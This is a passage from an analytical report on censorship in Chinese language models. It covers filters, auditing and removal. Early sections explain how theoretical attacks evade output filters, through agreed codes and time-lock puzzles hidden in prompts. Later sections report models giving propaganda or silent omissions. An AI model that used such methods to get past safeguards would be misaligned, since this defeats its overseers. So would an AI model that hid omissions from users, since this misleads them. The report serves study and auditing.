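Glukhov and colleagues' first argument concerns answers that contain computer programs, and relies on Rice's theorem, from the 1950s. The theorem implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter that reliably blocked every program with a forbidden behaviour would be such a procedure. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, so they treat it as a sign of difficulty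 in practice, not as proof about real systems.

The second argument covers text of limited length and is more relevant to political answers. Suppose a filter permits a soup recipe and forbids an account of the Tiananmen killings. A user could agree with the model on a code in which the recipe stands for the account. If $b$ is the forbidden text and $a$ the permitted one, there is always a reversible code $g$ with

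$$g(b) = a.$$

That user can then learn everything in the account from the recipe, so a rule about meaning should forbid the recipe. But the same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so a filter that checks only the output, without access to the code, must forbid everything or permit everything.

This proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes and that the user can reverse it. Models often make mistakes when encoding text, though Glukhov and colleagues point out that attached software tools could do the encoding instead. A filter that also checks the user's instructions might detect the code and block the exchange. The company could also restrict the chatbot to a list of approved answers, which would defeat the method but make the product much less useful.

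A user can get around even a word list by collecting several harmless answers in separate conversations and combining them into something the filter would have blocked. They could piece together an account of 1989 this way from answers about dates, places and people, although nobody has measured how often that would work on a Chinese service.

These arguments show that no filter can be perfect, but one could still be useful. A government has little reason to worry about secret codes if it mainly wants to keep the subject from people who ask about it in plain language.

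### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter normally uses much less computing power than the chatbot, to keep running costs down. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, at least for some models, an attacker can exploit this difference to get past the filter.

They use a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of work to solve. One version asks for

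$$f(n,r) = r^{(2^t)} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square $r$, take the remainder, and repeat this $t$ times. The person who created the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

For example, let $n = 3 \times 11 = 33$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. An outsider squares 2 ten times, reducing modulo 33 each time, and gets 16. The creator calculates $2^{10} = 1024$, divides by $(3-1)(11-1) = 20$, and keeps the remainder, 4. Then $2^4 = 16$ gives the same answer almost at once. In a real puzzle, the primes are enormous and $t$ may be in the millions.

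The attacker uses the solution to a puzzle as the key to encrypt a forbidden request. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits, so the attacker can use them in place of the random choices a language model makes when it picks its words. The resulting text reads like an ordinary prompt. The chatbot has enough computing time to recover the digits, solve the puzzle and answer the request. A much faster filter doesn't have time to do this, and can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

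The proof works only if the filter is significantly faster than the model and can't inspect the model's weights. Harmless prompts must also vary enough to hide the digits, and time-lock puzzles must be as slow to solve as cryptographers believe.

The most important condition is that the model must look for and solve hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues construct such a model and admit that its behaviour may be contrived. They prove that filters can't protect every possible model, but not that the filter around DeepSeek or Qwen fails in this way. A second theorem covers output filters, including ones with more computing time than the model, but it too uses a specially constructed model, as well as a specially constructed definition of harm.

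Recent discoveries are a reason to check the assumption about puzzles. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the affected systems. The puzzle above uses the same kind of number as RSA, a widely used encryption method. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the research did not break the version of RSA used in online finance. That is reassuring, but the puzzle would still fail if someone found a faster way to do the repeated squaring or built a large quantum computer.

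Cryptographers have also built time-lock puzzles that they hope will resist quantum computers. These puzzles are based on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic's models recently found a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, and a group of cryptographers reviewed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack applies to lattices with extra algebraic structure, and other results in the same collection strengthen the case for lattices without it. A puzzle built on unstructured lattices therefore looks at least as safe as before.

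A third result is an indirect reason for caution about Ball and colleagues' theorem. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers had based many other results on it until OpenAI refuted it in October, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Ball and colleagues' theorem still stands because it doesn't rely on this hypothesis. But it does rely on a hardness assumption of the same general kind, and such assumptions can turn out to be false even after experts have used them for decades. The argument about secret codes needs no such assumption.

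If someone found a fast way to solve time-lock puzzles, the proof would no longer hold, but political filters would hardly improve, because users get past them with ordinary rewording.

### What happens when the news changes?

A company can add a name to a keyword list within minutes of a scandal, about as fast as it can edit a system prompt, and the filter will apply it to the next question. Retraining the model takes far longer and doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded.

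Even if one company can update its keyword list quickly, others may not. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered with the Chinese regulator, according to CEIAS, so an urgent order might require hundreds of companies to change their lists. Each list works only if someone has anticipated the words people will use.

A rule learned in training can sometimes cover an event that happened afterward. In July 2025, news broke that hundreds of Chinese children had lead poisoning from food contaminated with industrial pigments. When RSF asked DeepSeek about it at the height of the controversy, the chatbot replied that protecting people's lives and health was the government's priority and that the government was already investigating. It answered follow-up questions about who was responsible just as vaguely.

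A filter that can only block text could not have produced those replies. The model may have learned to reassure people about any public scandal, which requires no knowledge of this one. The message could also have come from official statements in web search results, but RSF doesn't report whether search was on.

A general habit like this doesn't help when the official position on a particular person changes. If the government dismisses a minister, a model trained the year before may keep praising him until the company retrains it. The filter can block his name the same day, but it will block the official account of his dismissal along with the old praise.

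## Who can tell that a rule is being enforced?

An app user, an auditor sending questions through an API and a researcher with the model's weights each see a different part of a chatbot, and none of them sees all three layers. The researcher can examine the model most closely but can't see the output filter.

| Observer | Weights | System prompt | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of the app | Answers only | Nothing, unless the company publishes it or the model repeats it | Blocked and deleted answers |
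| Auditor with API access | Answers to thousands of questions | The auditor's own; the app's stays hidden | Error codes, perhaps from a different filter than the app's |
| Researcher with the weights | Answers, activations and the effect of changing them | The researcher's own, or none | Nothing |

### In the app

A user who watches an answer vanish knows that something blocked it, but gets no such sign when the chatbot fluently gives the official account. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) makes the same point and cites research in which five turns of conversation moved undecided voters' preferences by nearly four percentage points. Pan and Xu, quoted by Euronews (2026), similarly write that censorship in Chinese models may affect users' "very awareness of being censored".

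DeepSeek's R1 models display their reasoning but often leave it blank on forbidden subjects, which gives users another clue that a rule is being enforced. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested how well blank reasoning predicts a refusal, using 300 answers from DeepSeek-R1-70B, one of the smaller models DeepSeek distilled from R1. Half of the answers were refusals. The reasoning was blank in 96 percent of the refusals, but only 60 percent of the answers with blank reasoning were refusals. The rest were brief replies to harmless questions or longer replies that followed the Communist Party's position. Blank reasoning therefore sometimes indicates soft censorship too, but it also often appears when nothing is being censored.

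Asking the same question in another language may reveal more. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, collected more than 4,400 answers on subjects sensitive to Beijing from models that European companies offer. Of the 70 answers in Chinese from Mistral Medium, the French model behind the chatbot Le Chat, 69 denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang. None of its answers in French or English did, but there were far fewer of them. Of 138 answers from American models, 2 denied the camps.

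Someone who used Le Chat only in French would have no hint of these denials, and a Chinese speaker would hardly expect them from a French product. Mistral may not be enforcing any rule, since Chinese training text could have produced the denials. Training text is a less convincing explanation for Mistral Large 4, which refused in Chinese to write tributes for the anniversary of 4 June 1989 and sometimes cited Chinese law.

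A user can also read the traffic between browser and server, as Ablove and colleagues did, or look up the system prompt if the company publishes it, but few will do either.

### Counting from outside

An auditor can compare many models on the same questions. Noels and colleagues analysed 156,486 answers from 14 models to the request "Tell me about", followed by the name of a political figure. They put the request to each model in every official UN language it supported.

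To measure hard censorship, the team counted error messages and refusals that recurred word for word. They used a language model to compare each remaining answer with the person's Wikipedia page and classify it as describing the same person, describing someone else or refusing. Refusals made up 3.3 percent of all answers. Another 8.8 percent didn't match the person, and the team set these aside as hallucinations because they thought a company was unlikely to cause them on purpose. The method would therefore discard an answer like the one Pan and Xu got from a Chinese model, that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist.

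To measure soft censorship, the team had a Google model check the remaining answers against the UN's development goals, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a list of international crimes such as genocide. For each item, the model recorded whether the answer credited the person with advancing the cause, accused them of harming it, did both or did neither. If at least 80 percent of the models made the same point about someone, the team counted its absence from another model's answer as an omission. With twelve models, for example, at least ten would have to mention a general's war crimes before leaving them out counted as an omission.

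The Russian models most often refused questions about people born in Russia, while DeepSeek and Qwen most often refused questions about people born in China. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filter on, most often refused questions about people from the United States and other developed countries. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but often left out information that other models mentioned.

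Noels and colleagues conclude that censorship usually takes either the hard or the soft form, rarely both. The Russian model YandexGPT is an exception, with high rates of both. Part of this pattern comes from the method, because a model can't omit anything from an answer it refuses to give. If it refuses to discuss the most sensitive people, they don't count toward its soft score.

The evidence on soft censorship of Chinese figures is especially limited. In English, there was a consensus among the models about crimes for only 9 of the 57 people born in China, so each person changes a model's omission rate by about 11 percentage points. Models with many omissions also tended to produce shorter answers, and most of the models used to set the standard were Western.

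The form of a refusal gives some evidence about which layer produced it. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned error messages, and fixed refusals came mainly from the two Russian models, which suggests that all four had filters. Gemini's filter could be tested more directly, because Google lets API customers switch off most of it. Gemini refused more with the filter on, but the two runs used different versions of the model, so the filter may not account for the whole difference.

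Without such a switch, an auditor of a closed model has to infer from a refusal's wording which layer produced it. A company could make that nearly impossible by having its filter phrase each refusal differently.

### What counts as a balanced answer?

The Aleph Alpha benchmark mentioned earlier, published on 28 September 2026, scores answers directly rather than by checking for what most models mention. Researchers chose its 967 questions by hand, on subjects such as Xinjiang, the political opposition and internet censorship. The six Chinese models gave balanced answers 17 to 41 percent of the time. Jarvis AI reports that Claude Sonnet 5, an American model, scored 70 percent and the French Mistral Small 92 percent. Because these models also fell short of 100 percent, the Chinese models' results look less extreme when compared with theirs than with a perfect score.

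The balanced share is also a poor guide to what a user would notice. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. If at least 17 percent of its answers were balanced, no more than about a sixth can have been propaganda or evasion. A model that never refused and gave balanced answers 41 percent of the time would rank higher, but the other 59 percent of its answers would be slanted or evasive, and the user would see no open refusal.

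A scorer can miss a slant that comes late in an answer. When Aleph Alpha asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States, the answer described the American situation fairly evenly, then ended with a defence of China's approach to governing the internet. A scorer who checked only the facts about the United States would pass this answer.

Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments and companies as an alternative to foreign suppliers, so it benefits when Chinese models do badly. But it published its method and sample answers, which lets others check the scoring.

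Even after a tester has classified every answer, the way refusals are counted can determine whether a model looks critical of China or supportive of it. Ozerov lets readers of his charts count a refusal as neutral, count it as favourable to China or leave it out. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions, criticises China in 30 answers and favours it in 10. On his scale from −1 (critical) to +1 (favourable), its average is −0.2 if refusals count as neutral, +0.4 if they count as favourable and −0.5 if they are left out.

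Hand-picked questions are another weakness, because they reflect what the tester already suspects. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses questions generated from a complete copy of Wikipedia to avoid this. That could reveal a slant on subjects nobody thought to test, but it would take many questions. If one article in a thousand touches a censored subject, 10,000 random questions will include only about ten useful ones. The method also relies on a language model to decide which answers are biased.

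### Searching for rules nobody listed

Rager and colleagues instead used the model itself to generate the subjects. Their program relies on prefilling, in which a tester writes the first words of the model's answer or reasoning and the model continues.

The program asks about "a sensitive topic" and begins the model's reply with a statement that it remembers the full list of forbidden topics, which the model then continues with a list. The program keeps up to ten items, drops duplicates, and has the model write six requests about each new item and then respond to them. If the model refuses at least half the time, the item counts as forbidden and becomes the starting point for another round. The refusal check is essential because a model pushed into listing forbidden topics will probably name some even if it has none.

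The team tested how much the program missed by running it on Tulu 3, whose developers have published the 36 topics they trained it to refuse. The program found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts by the paper's headline count, or 30 by its category breakdown. Just asking Tulu to list its forbidden topics revealed 28, so the program added little.

The program was much more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B. Direct questions did not reveal the politically sensitive topics, but the program found that the model refused to discuss Taiwan, human rights, protests, the COVID-19 pandemic and censorship itself. Llama 3.3, the Meta model that DeepSeek had built it from, did not refuse those topics.

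These refusals could still be rare in practice, as *R1dacted*'s results for the distilled models suggest. The program searches for subjects that cause refusals and tests them with requests the model wrote, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary question would be refused.

The team also tested R1-1776-70B, a version of the DeepSeek model that the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove its censorship. The full version, which stores each weight in 16 bits, answered freely. When the team compressed the weights to 8 bits to save memory, the model refused questions on ten groups of political topics, including Tiananmen.

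Compression rounds every weight, and the retraining may have changed many of them only slightly. If the software rounds to one decimal place, for example, a weight that went from 0.42 to 0.44 in retraining becomes 0.4, just as it would have without retraining. Rager and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Perplexity's own API had the same problem, because the company had evaluated the full version and then served the compressed one. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Rager and colleagues argue that the discovery supports open-ended searches, since Perplexity had found no censorship with its fixed set of questions. But Perplexity might have found the problem with those same questions if it had tested the version its customers were using.

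The method detects refusals but not slanted answers, and it can't show whether a refusal came from deliberate training or from the data. It also requires prefilling, which Anthropic's API allowed at the time but the APIs for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not, so outside auditors couldn't use it on most closed models.

### Comparing two models from the inside

A researcher who has a model's weights can also look for a slant in its activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared the activations of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They fed the same text to both models and trained a program to describe the activations as combinations of features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a particular subject or behaviour.

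They reserved one set of features $Q$ for Qwen, another set $L$ for Llama and a third set $S$ for both. If $x$ stands for a model's activations, $f_i$ for the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ for its pattern in that model, the program learns

$$x^{\text{Qwen}} \approx \sum_{i \in Q \cup S} f_i\, d_i^{\text{Qwen}}, \qquad x^{\text{Llama}} \approx \sum_{i \in L \cup S} f_i\, d_i^{\text{Llama}}.$$

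A pattern that helps describe Qwen but has no counterpart in Llama should end up in $Q$. The program trained on 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chats.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in Qwen that they call "CCP alignment". Without adjustment, Qwen refused a question about Tiananmen Square. When they strengthened the feature, Qwen produced something close to propaganda, and when they weakened it, the answer became more truthful. Over 30 prompts, with a Claude model judging the answers, adjusting the feature changed Qwen's answers in the expected direction but had almost no effect on Llama's. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it produced claims of American superiority.

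The Communist Party feature appeared in every repeat of the training with different settings or random starting points. Narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared only in some runs. A similar feature also appeared in a second comparison, in a DeepSeek model, but that model was built on Qwen3-8B, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

The search was also less open-ended than it sounds. Most of the features the program assigned to one model didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken filtered them for worrying descriptions. Earlier research had also led them to expect political features. A better example of an unexpected discovery is the feature they found in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyrighted text.

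They make no claim about whether deliberate training or the data produced these features. Finding the cause usually requires access to the training data, and a result from Aleph Alpha shows how that might help. The company found the party line in 17 percent of answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American chipmaker Nvidia. It connected this to about 3,500 of the model's 9.3 million training records, which DeepSeek and Qwen models had generated.

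That is only 0.04 percent of the records, far below the 1 percent that had a large effect in *R1dacted*'s experiment, so the link needs more evidence. Jarvis AI treats it as Aleph Alpha's interpretation. Retraining the model without that 0.04 percent would test the link directly.

### Is open blocking more honest?

Jarvis AI argues that DeepSeek V4 Pro's many refusals are easier to interpret than a long answer full of political phrases, because the user can see that the subject is off limits. The user can then look elsewhere, whereas someone who gets a confident official account may not know that anything is missing. RSF describes Chinese chatbots presenting documented facts as "baseless speculation", which could leave users worse informed than before they asked.

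The main objection is that open blocking still withholds the facts. A refusal gives readers nothing to search for, whereas a slanted account of 1989 might at least mention that students protested in Beijing. Knowing that an answer is missing also helps less in mainland China, where the Great Firewall blocks many other sources.

A government can also order tighter blocking at any time. A service that openly refuses to discuss ten subjects this month could refuse a hundred next month, and users might come to accept the refusal notices as routine.

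Open blocking withholds answers, and a company can block more over time. The second objection seems weaker, because a company can also increase how much it shapes answers without telling users. It can edit a hidden system prompt or retrain its hosted model, and users may never notice. When a service blocks openly, outsiders can at least count the blocks from month to month. Open blocking therefore seems preferable where people have other sources, though the chatbot still leaves their question unanswered.

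Under its localisation policy, OpenAI promises to notify users when it omits information because the law requires it. The notice will give the type of information and the reason for removing it, but not the information itself. A user would get the rest of the answer along with a warning that it is incomplete. OpenAI also promises to identify anything it adds.

A promise to tell users when content has been withheld is easier to keep with a filter than with training. Software that removes a passage can record the removal, but a model trained to avoid a subject would have to recognise and report its own omission. The smaller Qwen model that Casademunt and colleagues tested did worse than chance at this. Users also can't tell whether an answer without a notice is complete. An auditor could check by asking the same question in two countries and comparing the answers.

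Chinese companies are less free to use open blocking, because the national standard limits how often a model may refuse questions about China's history and political system.

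## How can each kind of enforcement be removed later?

Rules outside the weights are the easiest to remove. A filter isn't carried over when someone else hosts the model, and whoever runs a model can delete its system prompt. A trained-in rule lasts until someone changes the weights, and a fact missing from the pretraining data has to be supplied from another source.

### Leaving the company's servers

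Someone who uses the official app can't switch off its filter, but if the model is open-weight, they can use a copy elsewhere. The main obstacle is memory. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes. Compressing it to 4 bits per weight reduces that to about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good home graphics card. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, takes up about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits, so most people who want it without DeepSeek's filter have to pay a hosting company.

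A system prompt costs its operator nothing to delete. The exception is a rule that has already spread to another model through distillation.

An operator can also try to counteract a trained-in rule with a prompt, without changing the weights. This works only partly, since none of the methods Casademunt and colleagues tried removed all of Qwen3's false answers. Multiverse Computing (2026), which released modified versions of the Chinese models GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6, argues for changing the weights because users could bypass a fix that relies on a prompt or filter.

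### Retraining DeepSeek-R1

Retraining removes a rule in much the same way that post-training added it. The developer collects questions that the model evades, pairs them with frank answers, and adjusts the weights until such answers become likely. The developer does not need to know where in the weights the rule is, but the adjustments can damage the model's other abilities.

Two American companies retrained R1 within about three months of its release in January 2025. Perplexity was first, releasing R1 1776 on 18 February. According to the *R1 1776* entry in There's AI For That, a directory of AI products, Perplexity identified about 300 subjects that the Chinese Communist Party censors and collected about 40,000 user prompts on them in several languages. It then trained the model on answers that included written reasoning, which R1 usually left blank on these subjects.

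To test the retrained model, Perplexity put together more than 1,000 questions in several languages. Human annotators and language models estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity's download page, *R1 1776*, also reports that the model performed as well as R1 on several mathematics and reasoning tests, and concludes that the retraining did not affect its core reasoning.

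However, when Microsoft tested Perplexity's R1 1776 against its own retrained version of R1, released in April 2025, R1 1776 did significantly worse than the others on mathematics problems in Chinese. Microsoft was comparing a rival's model with its own, but the finding is specific enough for others to check. A claim of "no loss of ability" therefore depends on which abilities the developer tests.

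Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* describes a far larger training set, with about 350,000 multilingual examples on subjects where people had reported bias and 110,000 examples from a public dataset that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The safety examples are meant to preserve those refusals, since a developer who weakens political refusals may also weaken refusals of dangerous requests. Cyberey and Evans found that the two can share a pattern inside a model. On 320 harmful requests, Microsoft's model produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776.

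According to the Azure listing for *MAI-DS-R1*, Microsoft used DeepSeek-R1 itself to generate the reasoning and final answers for both sets of training questions. If the answers on political subjects were frank, R1 must already have contained much of the missing information, which fits the evidence that censored models have information they leave out of their answers. However, any slant that remained in R1's answers would have carried over to the new model.

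Microsoft then tested its model on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages about subjects that R1 had blocked. It reports that 99.3 percent were unblocked, the same rate as for R1 1776. (Its summary reads "blocked", evidently a slip.) Perplexity apparently reached the same rate with less than a tenth as many examples, so most of Microsoft's data wasn't needed just to stop the refusals.

Microsoft also scored each answer from 0 to 4 for relevance to the question, and its model scored higher than R1 1776. But a relevant answer isn't necessarily accurate. An answer explaining why the army was right to clear Tiananmen Square is relevant to a question about 1989, and would count as unblocked. The test is good evidence that the hard censorship was almost gone, but much weaker evidence about the soft censorship, which made up most of what *R1dacted* found in the original model. Microsoft warns that its model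 may retain biases from R1.

Few people seem to have used Microsoft's version. OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* reported that no hosting company on its platform had offered the model since 12 December 2025. Most people can't run a model of that size themselves, so publishing uncensored weights did not by itself give them an uncensored chatbot.

### Editing and retraining Qwen

By late 2026, several companies were modifying much smaller Qwen models, some by editing the weights more directly. Whatever the method, the new weights are

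$$\theta' = \theta + \Delta,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta$ for the change. In retraining, $\Delta$ builds up from many small adjustments on example answers. In weight editing, the developer first looks for a pattern in the model's activations that accompanies the unwanted behaviour, then calculates a change that weakens it. Cyberey and Evans turned such patterns down while a model was running, and an edit makes the change permanent. Editing can need far fewer example answers, but it works only as well as the pattern matches the censorship and nothing else.

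Interpretic AI released an edited version of Qwen3.8-27B on 31 October 2026. It gave 4 censored answers to the 113 sensitive questions from Pan and Xu's study, compared with 98 from the original. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* notes that the company describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and has published no paper or code.

Hirundo uses what it calls behavioural unlearning, extra training meant to remove one behaviour from a model while keeping its other abilities. On the company's own 500-question test, the share of answers judged censored, biased or propagandistic fell from 46.6 to 4.0 percent for the coding model Qwen3-Coder. For the general-purpose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Luria reports a fall from 89.8 to 2.8 percent. On ten other tasks, the modified coding model built working programs about as often as the original. The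 unlearning also shrank the gaps in code security discussed earlier.

The American company Nous Research retrained Qwen3.8-27B, the same model that Interpretic edited, and named the result Arete-27B. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) gives the most detail about its test. Nous wrote 803 prompts on seven subjects, including democracy, surveillance, education and the environment. For each prompt, it took two to four required facts from a dated source. The judge, xAI's Grok 4.7, recorded whether each answer included, omitted or contradicted each fact, and was not told which model had written the answer. The judge could mark an answer as propaganda only by quoting the phrase that adopted the official line. After retraining, the share of answers marked as propaganda fell from 22 to 0.9 percent.

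| Modified model | Starting model | Tester | Questions | Share of bad answers before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic's edit | Qwen3.8-27B | Interpretic | 113 | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Hirundo's coding model | Qwen3-Coder | Hirundo | 500 | 46.6% | 4.0% |
| Hirundo's general model | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Hirundo | 500 | 89.8% | 2.8% |
| Arete-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Nous | 803 | 22% | 0.9% |

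Retraining on this scale is cheap. Razzaq (2026), in *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B*, gives the size of the training set as 52.8 million tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight for each token, so one pass through the data takes about

$$6 \times (27 \times 10^9) \times (52.8 \times 10^6) \approx 8.6 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. At 400 trillion operations per second, a realistic speed for one modern AI chip, that is about six hours of work. The developer would need several chips to hold everything in memory, and preparing the examples and tests probably costs more than the computing.

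Removal was possible before any of these projects. In June 2024, Willison (2024) quoted a developer who found that some retrained versions of Qwen 2 seemed to have little or none of the original's censorship.

### How good is the evidence?

In every row of the table, the company that modified the model also ran the test. Like Hirundo and Interpretic, Nous has an interest in the results, because its model looks better if the numbers fall. As of 1 November, anoni.net, which reported on Interpretic and Hirundo, had found no outside replication of either company's results.

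The percentages also depend on the test. Interpretic found that the original Qwen3.8-27B censored 87 percent of its answers, while Nous found propaganda in 22 percent of answers from the same model. These figures can both be right because the tests differed. Interpretic's figure covers only the 113 questions classed as sensitive, asked in Chinese, whereas Nous worked from English-language sources on a wider range of subjects. Nous also counted an answer as propaganda only if it took the state's side, so a plain refusal just lowered the model's fact score. The remaining percentages in the last column of the table are therefore not a sound basis for ranking the methods.

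The set has only 113 questions, but if they were a random sample, 4 censored answers would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 1 to 9 percent, still far below 87 percent.

A more serious concern is that Pan and Xu's questions have been public since February 2026, so Interpretic could have adjusted its edit until its model's answers to them looked good. Without an account of the method, outsiders can't rule this out. Nous reduced the same risk by deleting every training prompt that overlapped with its test.

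Interpretic tested the political questions only in Chinese. Since R1's censorship varied a lot between Chinese, Korean and Farsi, a result in one language doesn't show what an edit does in another. Microsoft's test has better language coverage, with 11 languages.

Interpretic itself points out that an answer with no sign of censorship can still be wrong. Nous measured accuracy separately, scoring each answer from 0 to 5 for how many of the required facts it stated and giving 0 to any answer that contradicted any of them. The average rose from 2.32 for the original Qwen to 2.98 for Arete, still below the 3.65 scored by Mistral Large 4, a French model.

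The rise may not reflect any new knowledge. After the retraining, about 21 percent of the answers no longer contained propaganda. If all of those had scored 0 before and then scored about as well as Arete's average answer, the overall average would have risen by

$$0.21 \times 2.98 \approx 0.63,$$

which is nearly the whole gain of 0.66. This is only a rough check, because some of the propaganda answers did state the facts and so scored above 0. But it suggests that Arete mainly stopped denying things that Qwen already knew. The remaining errors needn't be censorship either. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model of similar size, scored 2.58, with propaganda in only 0.5 percent of its answers.

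There is little independent evidence on whether the changes last, and it is somewhat discouraging. Ozerov found that some retrained Qwen models favour China less, but that the original bias can still appear. Compression brought refusals back in a smaller version of R1 1776, as described earlier. Someone who buys a modified model should therefore test the exact version they will run, in the language and product where they will use it.

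Nous has made such checks easier by publishing its prompts, required facts, judging instructions and scoring scripts. Anyone could run Interpretic's and Hirundo's models on the same 803 questions. If both models did nearly as well as they did on the companies' own tests, the companies' claims would be much more convincing.

### Removing a slant or replacing it?

Nous says it trained Arete "to reinforce Western values" and does not present the model as neutral. One of its seven subjects is the state versus the free market. Nous used Inkling, an American model, as the teacher, so Arete may also have picked up Inkling's habits and omissions.

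This objection has limited force for questions of fact. If Qwen's answer is that nobody died in Beijing in June 1989 and Arete's is that soldiers killed civilians, the change is a correction, regardless of Nous's views on markets. The objection is stronger for questions of judgement, such as how much a government should own, because retraining may replace one trained-in view with another that is no easier for users to notice.

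Nous sees this variety as a benefit, arguing that the leading AI companies all have similar worldviews and that open weights let others build models with different ones. This is a reasonable case for having many models to choose from. But variety gives the user of any single model little protection unless the developer states what it changed, as Nous did.

### What if the facts were never learned?

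Retraining for frankness can bring out facts already in the weights, but not facts that censors deleted from the web before the developer collected the training data. Supplying those facts requires new documents, more training, or a search engine.

The best evidence on how long such a gap can last comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), which filtered documents about biological threats out of pretraining data. The study trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered data, then tried to restore the knowledge by training them on the kind of text that had been removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much as models protected only by post-training had withstood. The filtering did no visible damage to unrelated abilities.

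Arete's training set was small by that standard, at less than a fifth of 300 million tokens. If Qwen had lacked political facts as thoroughly as the filtered models lacked dangerous biology, Nous would probably have struggled to raise the model's fact score at all. The comparison is loose because the models differ in size and the training texts are of different kinds.

Biology is only an analogy for politics, and some of the differences should make political gaps easier to fill. Dangerous biology is a body of technical skill in which one step depends on others, so a few documents don't restore it. The main facts about the Tiananmen killings fit in a paragraph, and outside China there are plenty of books, news reports and eyewitness accounts to train on. Chinese developers' filters also seem to let some material through, since the Qwen models turned out to know a lot about well-known subjects.

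However, removing critical accounts of a government leaves the government's own version in the training data, whereas removing biology documents mostly just leaves a gap. Waight and colleagues found that official wording was especially common in Chinese text about political leaders and institutions. New training would have to weaken the official version as well as add the missing facts. Gaps are also likely to be worst for obscure events. If the only records of a small-town protest were posts that censors deleted within hours, there may be nothing left to train on.

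Adding search is often the simpler repair. The filtered biology models could still use dangerous information when someone included it in the prompt, and a chatbot that has never learned about a protest can likewise summarise a news report about it. Search works only if the results are unfiltered and the model hasn't been trained to ignore what they contain.

### Who inherits a rule that nobody removes?

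Many companies build products on Chinese models, and they take on whatever rules are in the weights unless someone removes them. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that in the first half of 2025, 39 percent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were based on a Qwen model. Luria cites a figure that by October 2026, 70 percent of new fine-tuned models were based on a Chinese model.

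Censorship has done little to slow the global adoption of Chinese AI. Most businesses choose a model for its price and quality, and a customer service assistant rarely needs to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that when Baidu launched Ernie Bot in 2023, many observers expected political restrictions to hold Chinese chatbots back.

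On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of these models. Its examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The report found that companies adopt the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. It calls the trend a security risk and warns that removing the models later would take years. It recommends barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

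The estimate of years is for replacing the models, which is a much bigger job than removing a rule from them. A company that replaces its model has to redo its own training and retest every feature that uses the model. If modifications like Hirundo's work as advertised, a company could keep the model and change only its weights. That would address inherited censorship, but not the committee chairs' wider concern about relying on Chinese technology.

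Sometimes the company most affected is several steps away from the original developer. A company that builds its product on one of the decision models described earlier may not know that Qwen is involved.

Hirundo's work on decision models suggests that a repair can pass down the same chain. Hirundo made a small update to the Qwen part of 17 such models, which users had downloaded about 1.2 million times in the previous 30 days. Leybovich reports that the models' accuracy barely changed on a public test of 110,520 requests, and that no model lost more than one point.

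The repair was less complete on some models than on others. After the repair, the model d3, from vLLM Semantic Router, still rated requests about China 9.7 points more deserving of restriction than matching requests about other places. That is almost as large as the gap in one of Cloudflare's models before any repair.

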